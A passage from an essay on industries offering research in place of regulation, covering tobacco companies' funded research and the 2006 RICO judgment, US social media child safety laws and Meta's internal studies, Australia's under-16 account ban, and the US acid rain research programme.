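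From 1966 to 1990 the council also ran a separate programme, Special Projects, which the advisory board did not control. The companies said at trial that they had funded it "for litigation and regulatory purposes", but insisted that the work was of high quality and the scientists independent. They had asked recipients to use the words "Special Project" when acknowledging the money, to avoid confusion with the board's grants, though the label would have helped only readers who knew what it meant. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and other sources to examine how the industry's lawyers helped select projects and how the companies used the results to influence policy.

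### Two disputed projects

The government accused the council of dropping research that came too close to an answer. Its main example was a set of experiments in which the laboratory Microbiological Associates exposed mice to cigarette smoke to see whether they developed lung cancer. In January 1979 Thomas Osdene, a scientist at Philip Morris, complained that the programme's main mission seemed to be "to prove that smoking causes cancer". In mid-1980 the advisory board turned down a proposal for a third long-term study.

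The companies had a fairly strong reply. The council had paid for the first two studies in full, and the first had produced no lung cancers. The laboratory's project director, Carol Henry, agreed that the board could reasonably have expected the third to fail as well. There was no evidence that the board had seen Osdene's memo. The council published the laboratory's final report unchanged in 1984, with an added foreword that one of the scientists later called "seriously misleading" but conceded was "technically true". Two years later the scientists reported in a journal that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs, using a looser statistical threshold than they had planned. The council paid for their time writing the article.

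So this project does not show that the council suppressed the science. Osdene's complaint is still revealing, because the companies had told the public in 1954 that they wanted research on smoking and disease, which would obviously include a study that might prove the link.

The evidence on the other project consists of two people's conflicting accounts. Gary Huber, who ran a smoking research programme at Harvard with tobacco money, recalled being told that he was losing his funding because he was "getting too close to some things". Arthur Stevens, a witness for the companies, denied that this had happened. The companies blamed problems with Harvard's facilities and pointed out that they had supported the work for eight years.

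### What the research was good for

Some of the science was useful. Most of the publications appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The surgeon general, the government's chief spokesman on public health, cited council-funded work in his reports, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited it when it claimed authority over tobacco in 1996. The companies' expert gave unchallenged testimony that together they had cited it hundreds of times. The expert also testified that no grantee had ever complained of interference.

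But the companies could benefit from the research without corrupting it. Until the council's research reached a conclusion, they could say that science had not settled the question. Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the method in a memo of 1 May 1972 quoted by SourceWatch. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending the right to smoke, and encouraging objective research as "the only way to resolve the question of health hazard".

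The demand for experimental proof made it easier for tobacco companies to promise research instead of accepting rules. In 1961 Lewis Robbins, who ran cancer control at the US Public Health Service and had no apparent reason to help the industry, concluded that there was "no proof" that smoking caused cancer. He expected proof to come from experiments, and did not expect the matter to be settled in his lifetime. Nobody could ethically assign thousands of people to smoke for thirty years, and mice were poor substitutes, so waiting for experimental proof meant waiting more or less indefinitely.

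The surgeon general ended the scientific wait, though not the political one, by asking a committee to judge the existing evidence. The committee relied heavily on epidemiology, the statistical study of disease in populations, and concluded in its January 1964 report that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies' research programme continued for another 35 years. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* criticises government, universities, foundations and health organisations for an "addiction to money for endless research, not action", and traces that strategy to the cigarette companies' creation of their research committee in 1954. Around 1970 the government's National Cancer Institute had company representatives on the committee that planned its work on a less hazardous cigarette, because it assumed that manufacturers wanted one and knew how to make it.

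### What the companies knew

Before the 1964 report, the companies could reasonably argue that the question was open. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler agreed with them that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964. But she also found that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence during those years while jointly denying it in public.

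Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo on 17 July 1963, reproduced by PBS, to prepare for the surgeon general's report. He wrote that whatever the companies might say to limit the report's impact, they had to "face the fact" that a "responsible and qualified group" had reached a view. He also described the research committee as a public relations operation, even if its grants were sound. PBS notes that executives continued to deny the dangers for more than thirty years.

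The companies' lawyers later accepted that the report's conclusions became the scientific consensus after 1964. In public, the industry still insisted in 1966 that there was "no proof", according to Brandt. Joseph Cullman, chief executive of Philip Morris, said in a 1971 interview that "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous".

In 1969, someone at Brown & Williamson proposed answering critics of smoking by adding text to cigarette advertisements. The proposal is the best-known document in the case. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and was also the means of "establishing a controversy". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the passage. This is manufactured doubt, an effort to make a question look open after the evidence has largely settled it.

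The companies objected that the quotation was selective, because the memo's author had also written in it "Truth is our message" and advised the company to "stick to well documented facts". The author may well have believed that the facts favoured cigarettes, but the plan was to establish a controversy first and present those facts afterwards. The company had to create that controversy because the scientific one was largely over by 1969.

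The industry slowly changed its position on whether smoking caused disease. In 1984 the Tobacco Institute decided that the public no longer found the industry's position credible, and tried to say as little as possible about it. The companies then began to admit that smoking was a "risk factor", and by 1997 they had decided to defer to the surgeon general on the question.

In court, the companies' lawyers used the old uncertainty about smoking's harms as a defense. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, described their argument as "everyone knew but no one had proof" in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). On this account, a smoker who started in 1962 had always known that cigarettes were bad and had only himself to blame, while the companies had been right to keep asking for evidence. These claims are awkward to combine, because if people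 knew enough in 1962 to be responsible for their own lung cancer, the government probably knew enough to require a warning.

### The 2006 judgment

The US government sued the companies in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organised crime that also allows civil suits. Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months. The evidence included 14,000 documents, live testimony from 84 witnesses and written testimony from 162, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs* (2009). Kessler had already fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven executives had broken an order to preserve documents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The companies said employees had deleted emails by accident.

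The companies' main defence was that they had kept every promise in the Frank Statement by creating the committee, appointing respected scientists and paying for the research. They argued that disagreeing with a consensus is not fraud, and that the government had never shown that the people who said "not proven" believed otherwise. They also doubted that a promise to fund research had led anyone to buy cigarettes.

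Kessler ruled against most of them on 17 August 2006. In a later *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, she recalled that her judgment contained more than 4,000 findings of fact and rested on "overwhelming evidence". *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes one finding that, over about fifty years, different companies had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research", partly to protect themselves in lawsuits and partly to avoid regulation.

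For lack of proof, Kessler rejected the government's claim that the companies had kept safer cigarettes off the market on purpose, and she found the smallest company, Liggett, not liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009. It rejected the argument that free speech protected the companies' statements, because that protection does not cover deliberate falsehoods, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* explains. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

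The council had already been dissolved under a 1998 settlement between the companies and the states, and Kessler's order barred the companies from recreating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. She also ordered them to publish corrective statements about the health effects of smoking. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the parties disputed the wording for more than a decade, and the statements ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, beginning 63 years after the Frank Statement.

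This history is a poor guide to offers of research in general, though critics of social media and AI companies often cite it. By 1954 there was already substantial evidence that smoking was deadly, and over the next decade the companies came to know more than they admitted. The Hollywood studios had no comparable secret in 2007, when nobody knew what internet television would earn. It is also very hard to tell, when a company offers research, whether it is hiding evidence. The tobacco companies' concealment was exposed through leaks and court orders over about forty years.

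### A mild warning and a bar on stronger ones

The first binding federal terms followed the surgeon general's report. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, adopted a rule that would have required packs and advertisements to warn that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress replaced the rule with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From January 1966, packs carried a much weaker warning that did not mention cancer or death: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health."

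The act also pre-empted, or overrode, state and local law on cigarette labels. No state, city or federal agency could require a different health statement on a pack. There was a fair argument for a single national label, since fifty different ones would have been expensive to print and confusing to read. But Congress could have made that label a strong one, or set a minimum and let the states go further.

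| Law | Warning on packs | What it barred |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", from January 1966 | Any other required health statement on packs; any required health statement in advertisements until July 1969 |
| 1969 | "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health", from November 1970 | Other required statements on packs; state rules on cigarette advertising or promotion based on smoking and health |
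| 1984 | Four rotating warnings that named lung cancer, heart disease and other harms, from October 1985 | The same |
| 2009 | Nine stronger warnings with pictures, which the FDA may revise | State warnings on packs and state control of what advertisements say, but no longer state limits on when, where and how they appear |

The bar on warnings in advertisements was due to expire in July 1969, while the bar on other warnings on packs had no end date. As the date approached, the FTC revived its proposal for warnings in advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. Congress had to act or let the agencies go ahead. It passed a law that took cigarette commercials off the air from January 1971 and strengthened the warning on packs.

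The companies also gained from the new law. The advertising ban ended most of the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had to carry alongside the commercials, and the limits on state advertising rules had no expiry date. Brandt argues that whenever Congress took up tobacco and health, it either dismantled the proposed regulation or passed something that favoured the industry. The 1969 law only partly fits that description, because losing television advertising was a real loss for the companies.

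Even the mild warning helped the companies in court, because they could argue that every smoker had seen it and chosen to smoke anyway. By the early 1990s, according to Brandt, they had never paid a cent in litigation, and they publicised this to discourage other plaintiffs.

The Supreme Court decided how far the labelling laws protected tobacco companies from lawsuits in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case that began with Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer in 1984. It held that the 1965 law did not prevent smokers from suing for damages under state law. The 1969 law did prevent them from claiming that later advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings, but they could still sue over fraud, conspiracy or broken promises. A company that had used the required warning was therefore fairly safe unless it had lied, which made the internal papers much more valuable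 to plaintiffs. When the federal government sued, the companies argued again that the labelling law barred its claims, and Kessler rejected the argument in 2003.

The bar on state warnings on packs has survived every revision since 1965, but the wording of the warning has changed more easily. The first version lasted almost five years and the second fifteen. The 2009 set was meant to replace the four warnings of 1984, but the companies challenged its pictures in court, and packs still carried the 1984 texts in 2025. The 2009 law did loosen the bar at the federal level by letting the FDA change the warnings without a new act of Congress.

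The companies also promoted voluntary agreements on labels and marketing to forestall mandatory rules and gain access to governments, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. A 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company showed that the industry knew these agreements did not work.

It is hard to tell how many people the mild wording harmed. The share of American adults who smoked regularly fell from nearly half in the years before 1970 to about a quarter by the early 1990s, although the weaker warnings were in force for most of that period. Brandt attributes much of the decline to changing social attitudes and to evidence that smoke harms nonsmokers. That evidence supported limits on smoking in workplaces and restaurants, which states and cities could still pass because the labelling laws covered only packs and advertising.

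## Social media companies, research and child safety laws

Most national rules for social media in the United States still come from two laws that Congress passed in the 1990s, before Facebook existed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. When parents and legislators later demanded child safety rules, existing law already favored the companies, because families could rarely sue platforms over users' posts and a platform could treat a 13-year-old much like an adult.

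### Section 230

Section 230 was a response to two court decisions in New York. One court held that CompuServe, an early online service that did not moderate its message boards, was not responsible for its users' posts. In 1995 another court held that its rival Prodigy was responsible, because Prodigy had content guidelines and tried to enforce them. A service could therefore avoid liability by moderating nothing. Cox (2022), in *Section 230*, recalls that he, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote the law to remove that incentive when both were in the House of Representatives.

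They were also trying to stop a Senate proposal that would have made it a crime to post "indecent" material where anyone under 18 could see it. The Senate approved that proposal by 84 votes to 16 in June 1995, though 52% of the senators who voted for it had no internet connection. Only 26% of House members had an email address, according to Cox (2020), and the House backed the Cox-Wyden measure by 420 votes to 4. Congress included both measures in the final act, and the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997.

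At first, even the industry was unsure what Section 230 meant. Goldman (2026), a law professor who defends the statute, says in *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* that its reach became clear only in November 1997, when a federal appeals court decided *Zeran v. AOL*. Under that ruling, a service kept its protection even if someone had told it that a post was defamatory (Michigan Public, 2021).

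Congress could have made websites' protection from liability conditional, as it did for copyright in 1998. A website generally avoids copyright liability only if it removes infringing material after a complaint. One reason to treat other claims differently was that a website can recognise a pirated film more easily than it can judge whether an accusation is true. If complaints created liability, many sites would delete whatever anyone complained about.

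Critics often say that Congress wrote Section 230 for an infant industry, which would make it a clear case of lock-in. Cox and Wyden rejected this in a 2020 statement that Goldman quotes. They said they acted because no website could check everything its users posted, and that this had become more true as the internet grew. That is a good answer for posts, but a weaker one for a service that selects posts for each user and sends notifications to bring people back, which the message boards of 1995 did not do.

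Congress has narrowed the law twice in the past decade, for the promotion of commercial sex in 2018 and for intimate images in 2025. Goldman expects that a full repeal would pass either chamber overwhelmingly if it came to a vote. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, counts at least seven active bills to change or end the law. But the law's opponents disagree about what should replace it. Some complain that platforms leave up too much harmful material, and others that platforms take down too much.

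Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin have proposed a bill that would end Section 230 by 2027 to force a renegotiation, according to Larson (2026), in *Law that built the internet turns 30*. At present, the companies keep their protection if Congress agrees on nothing. Under the bill, they would lose it, which would give them a strong reason to accept a compromise. If the talks failed, every small forum with a comments section would lose protection too.

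### The age line at 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) quickly followed a study. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed 212 websites aimed at children and found that 89% collected personal information from them. Some asked about parents' incomes or Social Security numbers, according to the 2023 *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*. The FTC reported in June, and Congress passed the law the same year. A regulator had done the research, on a question that could be answered in a few months.

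The age limit was a compromise. Edward Markey, then a Democratic congressman, wanted to protect everyone under 16, but online retailers did not want to lose teenage customers. Civil liberties groups sided with the retailers because teenagers who needed a parent's permission might be unable to look up birth control or get help with abuse at home. Markey said of the limit, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," in Jargon (2022), *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood*.

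Accounts differ on whether the age of 13 had a scientific basis. *Why 13* (2021), published by the family online safety group FOSI, attributes it to negotiation between policymakers and industry rather than research on the adolescent brain. A former FTC official told Jargon that regulators had long used a similar age for marketing, and that studies showed children of 8 to 12 could tell advertisements from other content. Both accounts can be true, since the research concerned advertising. Nobody could have studied the effects of social media feeds on 13-year-olds in 1998.

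COPPA took effect in April 2000, four years before Facebook's launch, and its age limit has outlasted repeated attempts to raise it. The limit is written into the statute, so only Congress can change it, as was the case with the wording of cigarette warnings until 2009. Other parts of the law have changed more easily because Congress left the details to the FTC. In 2013 the FTC extended its rules to photographs, precise location and the cookies that track people between sites. In December 2023 it proposed further updates, including limits on how long companies may keep children's data.

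Platforms set 13 as their minimum age, and many children lied about their age to join. Harvard researchers who interviewed families over five years found that most parents took 13 for a safety rating, when it only marks the age at which a privacy law's protections end. The law generally applies to a general-audience service only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, and some services avoid that knowledge by not asking users their age, as the Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong* describes.

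Raising the age now would mean removing millions of teenagers from services they already use, or getting their parents' permission. It would probably mean checking adults' ages as well. Berin Szoka, of a free-market think tank, objected in Senate testimony that this would restrict anonymous speech. The objection has some force, and it has become harder to address as the number of users has grown.

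### Facebook's data for researchers

In April 2018 Facebook promised to share data with academics who wanted to study its effect on elections and democracy. Weeks earlier, newspapers had reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Two professors, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, set up an organisation called Social Science One to run the project. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and Facebook had no right to approve papers before publication. These terms formally gave researchers more independence than the tobacco companies' research committee had allowed.

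Facebook still controlled the data, and the main dataset took almost two years to arrive. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The dataset released in February 2020 covered about 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users had viewed or clicked on each one. Facebook had added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what a particular person had done, but the noise also made small effects harder to detect.

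In September 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not estimate. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published. By then, academics had spent more than a year on analyses that they had to check or redo.

Facebook had a real privacy reason to be careful about giving researchers more data, since an academic's app had gathered the data that reached Cambridge Analytica. Its omission of data also looks like a mistake, because the company had little to gain from leaving out something outsiders could detect. But researchers who depend on a company's goodwill can't check what it has left out or make it deliver on time. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers data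 for studying certain risks.

Facebook did not offer Social Science One in place of a particular rule, so it was not strictly deferral by study, and it was not about children. In December 2022, Congress included the Children and Media Research Advancement Act (CAMRA) in a spending package. The act directs federal health officials to support research on how technology affects children's development. It puts no safety duty on platforms and gives researchers no right to the platforms' data, terms that a company might favour. Its main Senate sponsor, Markey, wanted rules as well as research, and had been trying for years to raise the age in COPPA.

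### Meta's internal studies

Facebook (now Meta) was also doing its own research on teenagers. In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked the company for its findings on young people's mental health. Its six-page reply contained none of the studies. The company wrote that it was not aware of a consensus on how much screen time is "too much".

The Wall Street Journal published some of the findings the next month, from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram, which the company owns.

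The research design was weaker than these lines suggest. It combined surveys with small discussion groups, some with only 40 teenagers in all. The "one in three" came from a survey question that the researchers asked only girls who said they had recently had body image problems. Of those, 32% said Instagram made the problem worse, 22% said it made it better and about 46% saw no effect. In its public reply, the company pointed out that on eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

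The studies recorded people's own opinions about what caused their feelings and made no comparison with girls who did not use Instagram, so they cannot establish how much harm the service did. They were also much weaker than the evidence against cigarettes that tobacco companies had in 1963. Still, a senator deciding whether to write a rule would have wanted to see them, and the company had cited the lack of consensus among researchers while keeping its own research private.

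Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the study's method was flawed because participants may have expected to feel better. That is a legitimate concern about any study in which people know they have given something up, but a company that wanted an answer could have designed a better experiment. Independent researchers had already run similar ones.

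### The scientific dispute

Many scientists with no stake in the industry also think the evidence is unsettled. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). They found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Fassi and colleagues (2024) pooled 143 studies with about 1.1 million adolescents in *Social Media Use and Internalizing Symptoms in Clinical and Community Adolescent Samples*. The correlation between time on social media and symptoms such as anxiety and depression was 0.08 among adolescents with diagnosed or suspected mental health conditions, and similar among other adolescents. Only 11% of the studies had looked at adolescents with these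 conditions, who may be the most vulnerable.

Correlations of this kind do not show which way the effect runs, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. Experiments provide better evidence of cause. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues working with Meta, reports an experiment that paid about 35,000 American adults to leave one of the two services before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on an index of emotional well-being than those who left for one week, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations and came mainly from women under 25.

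Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that small averages miss most of the damage, partly because these experiments remove one person from a service while their friends stay on it. A girl who quits alone may lose touch with her friends, but if the whole class quit, they would have to meet some other way. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin came closer to testing this in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), which used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times from 2004. When it arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. This effect is larger than the deactivation results but still modest, and it comes from an early Facebook with no algorithmic video feed.

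Official reviews differ too. In 2023 the surgeon general warned that teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, and said nobody could yet conclude that it was safe enough for them. Later that year a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The committee was asking whether social media had been shown to be harmful, whereas the surgeon general had asked whether there was proof of its safety.

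A company that calls for more research on teenagers and social media is asking for something many independent scientists also want. But a few more years of research may not settle the matter, because detecting small effects takes long studies and the services keep changing while the studies run. Postponing rules to learn more is useful only if the research is likely to produce an answer, and much of the most helpful data is in the companies' own records.

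### Calls for regulation and fights over bills

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post in March 2019 that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. In November 2023 Meta called for a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloaded an app. A company can support one kind of law and oppose another without being hypocritical, but Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, would have borne much of the cost of Meta's proposal.

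Meanwhile, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, was challenging state laws in court. In September 2023 a federal judge blocked a California law that would have required websites to design their services with children in mind. In a passage that Bedoya quotes, she wrote that "the State provides no evidence of a harm to children's well-being" from some uses of data that the law restricted. American courts require strong justification for laws that restrict speech, so they can block a child safety law for lack of research, and a company that holds the relevant data benefits from not sharing it.

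The main federal proposal has been the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced in 2022. It would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression. Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the bill, while NetChoice and some civil liberties groups opposed it. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

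On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. The House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill received 11 more votes than it needed.

| | House: KIDS Act | Senate: KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | "Reasonable policies" against listed harms | "Duty of care" to prevent harms to minors |
| Harms named | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sale of drugs and alcohol | Also eating disorders, depression and anxiety |
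| Progress in 2026 | Passed the House in June | Left committee in August |

The difference in the list of harms matters because the science is least settled on depression and anxiety, while nobody disputes that sexual exploitation harms children. The House bill therefore imposes duties where the evidence is clear. Its package also includes what Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called "study bills" in an article on Techdirt. A generous reading is that the House wrote rules for the harms it was sure about and proposed research on the rest. Blumenthal had already called the House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026), and other senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

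Another dispute was over whether the federal bill should pre-empt state laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the compromise that reached the House floor allowed states to pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". The cigarette labelling law of 1965, by contrast, had barred stricter state rules. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, still feared that companies would cite a weak federal standard to defend themselves in lawsuits, much as the tobacco companies had cited the official warning.

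The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). There is no sign that the two chambers had settled their differences by early December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress starts in January will lapse. In November senators were instead hoping to use the annual defence bill to pass a narrower measure, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

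### Verdicts without a new law

Lawsuits moved faster than Congress. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. That same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law.

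The Los Angeles case got past Section 230 because the plaintiff's lawyers attacked the design of the services, such as endless feeds and automatic playback, rather than the posts. Goldman considers this distinction false. In his view, choosing how to arrange and present other people's posts is what a publisher does, so design claims bring back the liability that Congress meant to remove. If higher courts disagree with him, Section 230 could lose much of its effect on child safety cases without any change to its text.

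The sums are small for Meta, which takes in more than $375 million a day, but thousands of similar claims were pending. The jury also had an easier question to answer than the scientists did. It had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person, which could be true even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero.

Some families may never reach a jury because user agreements can send their disputes to private arbitration. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has relied on such agreements, according to Mollenkamp. In November 2026, Josh Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from using them when a child has been harmed online. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration did not reflect its safety record.

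### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia adopted a binding rule first and is studying its effects while the rule is in force. Since December 2025, the largest platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for systematic failures. The law requires an independent review within two years. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year study, whose first report drew on a survey of more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026).

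Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reported that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, while the share who used social media at all fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. These figures imply that at least 33.5% of children used a platform without an account before the ban and at least 39.4% did after it. Some children seem to have lost their accounts and kept watching without them, which the law does not forbid.

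A smaller study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The rise among older teenagers, whom the ban does not cover, suggests that use by younger ones might also have grown without it, though the small sample makes this evidence weak.

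The regulator blames the platforms for ineffective age checks. In March it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine. Holt (2026) noted in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that one fear about the ban has not yet come true, because the survey found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

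This evidence does not yet show whether the ban improves mental health, and it could not have after three months, when most of the children who had accounts before the ban still had one. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had all moved towards similar laws by June 2026, a month before eSafety released its first data.

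## Acid rain and the ozone layer

Like Australia, the countries that joined the earlier treaty to protect the ozone layer set a rule first and studied its effects afterwards. The United States instead paid for ten years of research on acid rain before it passed a law. In the early 1980s the science was unsettled on both problems, and industry groups asked for more research on each. Comparing the two cases can help show whether uncertainty forces governments to choose between waiting and fixing terms permanently.

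### Ten years of research on acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mainly from coal-fired power stations and vehicles, turn into acids in the air and fall back to earth. Scientists suspected that older power stations in the Midwest were harming lakes in New York, New England and eastern Canada, hundreds of miles away. Most of the people who would pay for controls therefore lived outside the regions that were losing fish.

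President Jimmy Carter proposed a ten-year research programme in August 1979, according to the National Academies, and Congress created it the following June. The programme, which became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), had an end date and a legal duty to report to Congress, unlike the tobacco companies' research committee. The existing Clean Air Act applied while it ran. Kulp notes in *Acid Rain* that power companies had needed sulphur controls on new plants since 1979. Older plants, however, faced weaker limits.

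GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, found that federal agencies had spent about $303 million on the programme between fiscal years 1982 and 1987. Annual spending rose from $17 million to about $86 million over that period. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* puts the programme's total cost at half a billion dollars.

The programme produced much more science than advice. The law required a report every January with any recommendations for action. Four of the first five reports came out 5 to 13 months late, and none recommended anything, because officials thought the science was still too uncertain. Fifty-nine officials from 12 agencies reviewed the text of one of them. The first overall assessment was due in 1985, but a new director of research decided to rework it, and by early 1987 he was promising it for that June. The programme had also cut back the economic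 research the law required, so it was doing least to find out whether controls would be worth their cost.

By then, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) had found that acid deposition had no significant effect on yields of corn, wheat and soybeans, and it no longer doubted that acid deposition had damaged some lakes and streams. The effect on forests was uncertain, and officials expected it to remain so after 1990. They had also spent $27 million on a computer model to predict how cutting emissions in one place would change the acid falling in another. The model was a year behind schedule, and they did not expect to finish testing it before the final assessment.

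The auditors concluded that legislators would still have to weigh avoidable damage against the cost of controls that might not work. Three more years of research could narrow that choice but would not remove it.

### What the research contributed to the 1990 law

Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments in the autumn of 1990, just as NAPAP's ten-year programme ended. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1991) said they followed "a decade of debate". The previous winter, J. Laurence Kulp, NAPAP's former director of research, had written that several bills before Congress would cut sulphur dioxide from coal plants by about half, or 10 million tons a year. He called this a "crash effort". Legislators had therefore roughly settled the size of the cut before NAPAP finished its work.

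In *NAPAP*, Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee called the research's influence on the acid rain law "virtually nil". He blamed late and poor communication, a failure to assess the findings, and politicians who wanted a law more than a full explanation. The programme itself credited the research with much more influence, writing that work in the 1980s by NAPAP and others "culminated in" the law (NAPAP, 2010).

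Findings can influence legislators before a final report comes out, and the finding about lakes was available years before the vote. But the politics had changed more than the science. The leading bill in 1990 came from President George H. W. Bush, who had taken office in 1989.

A better defence of the programme is that its data helped make the law workable. The amendments set a national cap on sulphur dioxide from power stations and let companies trade allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. To hand out allowances, the government needed to know how much fuel each plant had burned and how much sulphur dioxide it had emitted per unit of fuel. A plant that burned enough coal in a year to produce 20 million units of heat, and emitted 3 pounds of sulphur dioxide per unit, would have emitted 60 million pounds, or 30,000 tons. An error of 10% in either number would change the total by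 3,000 tons.

The U.S. Code defines a power plant's "actual 1985 emission rate" as the rate in NAPAP's emissions inventory. For the amount of fuel, it uses Department of Energy records, or NAPAP's inventory where those are missing. Russell's verdict is therefore too harsh about the details of the law, if not about its main target. But an inventory of power plants should not take ten years, and Congress could have ordered one without also studying lakes and forests.

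Whatever Carter intended, NAPAP gave opponents of controls a good reason to wait throughout the 1980s. It is harder to show that the program was the main cause of the delay. Members of Congress introduced several acid rain bills every year, and members from coal states had grounds to oppose them even without a study.

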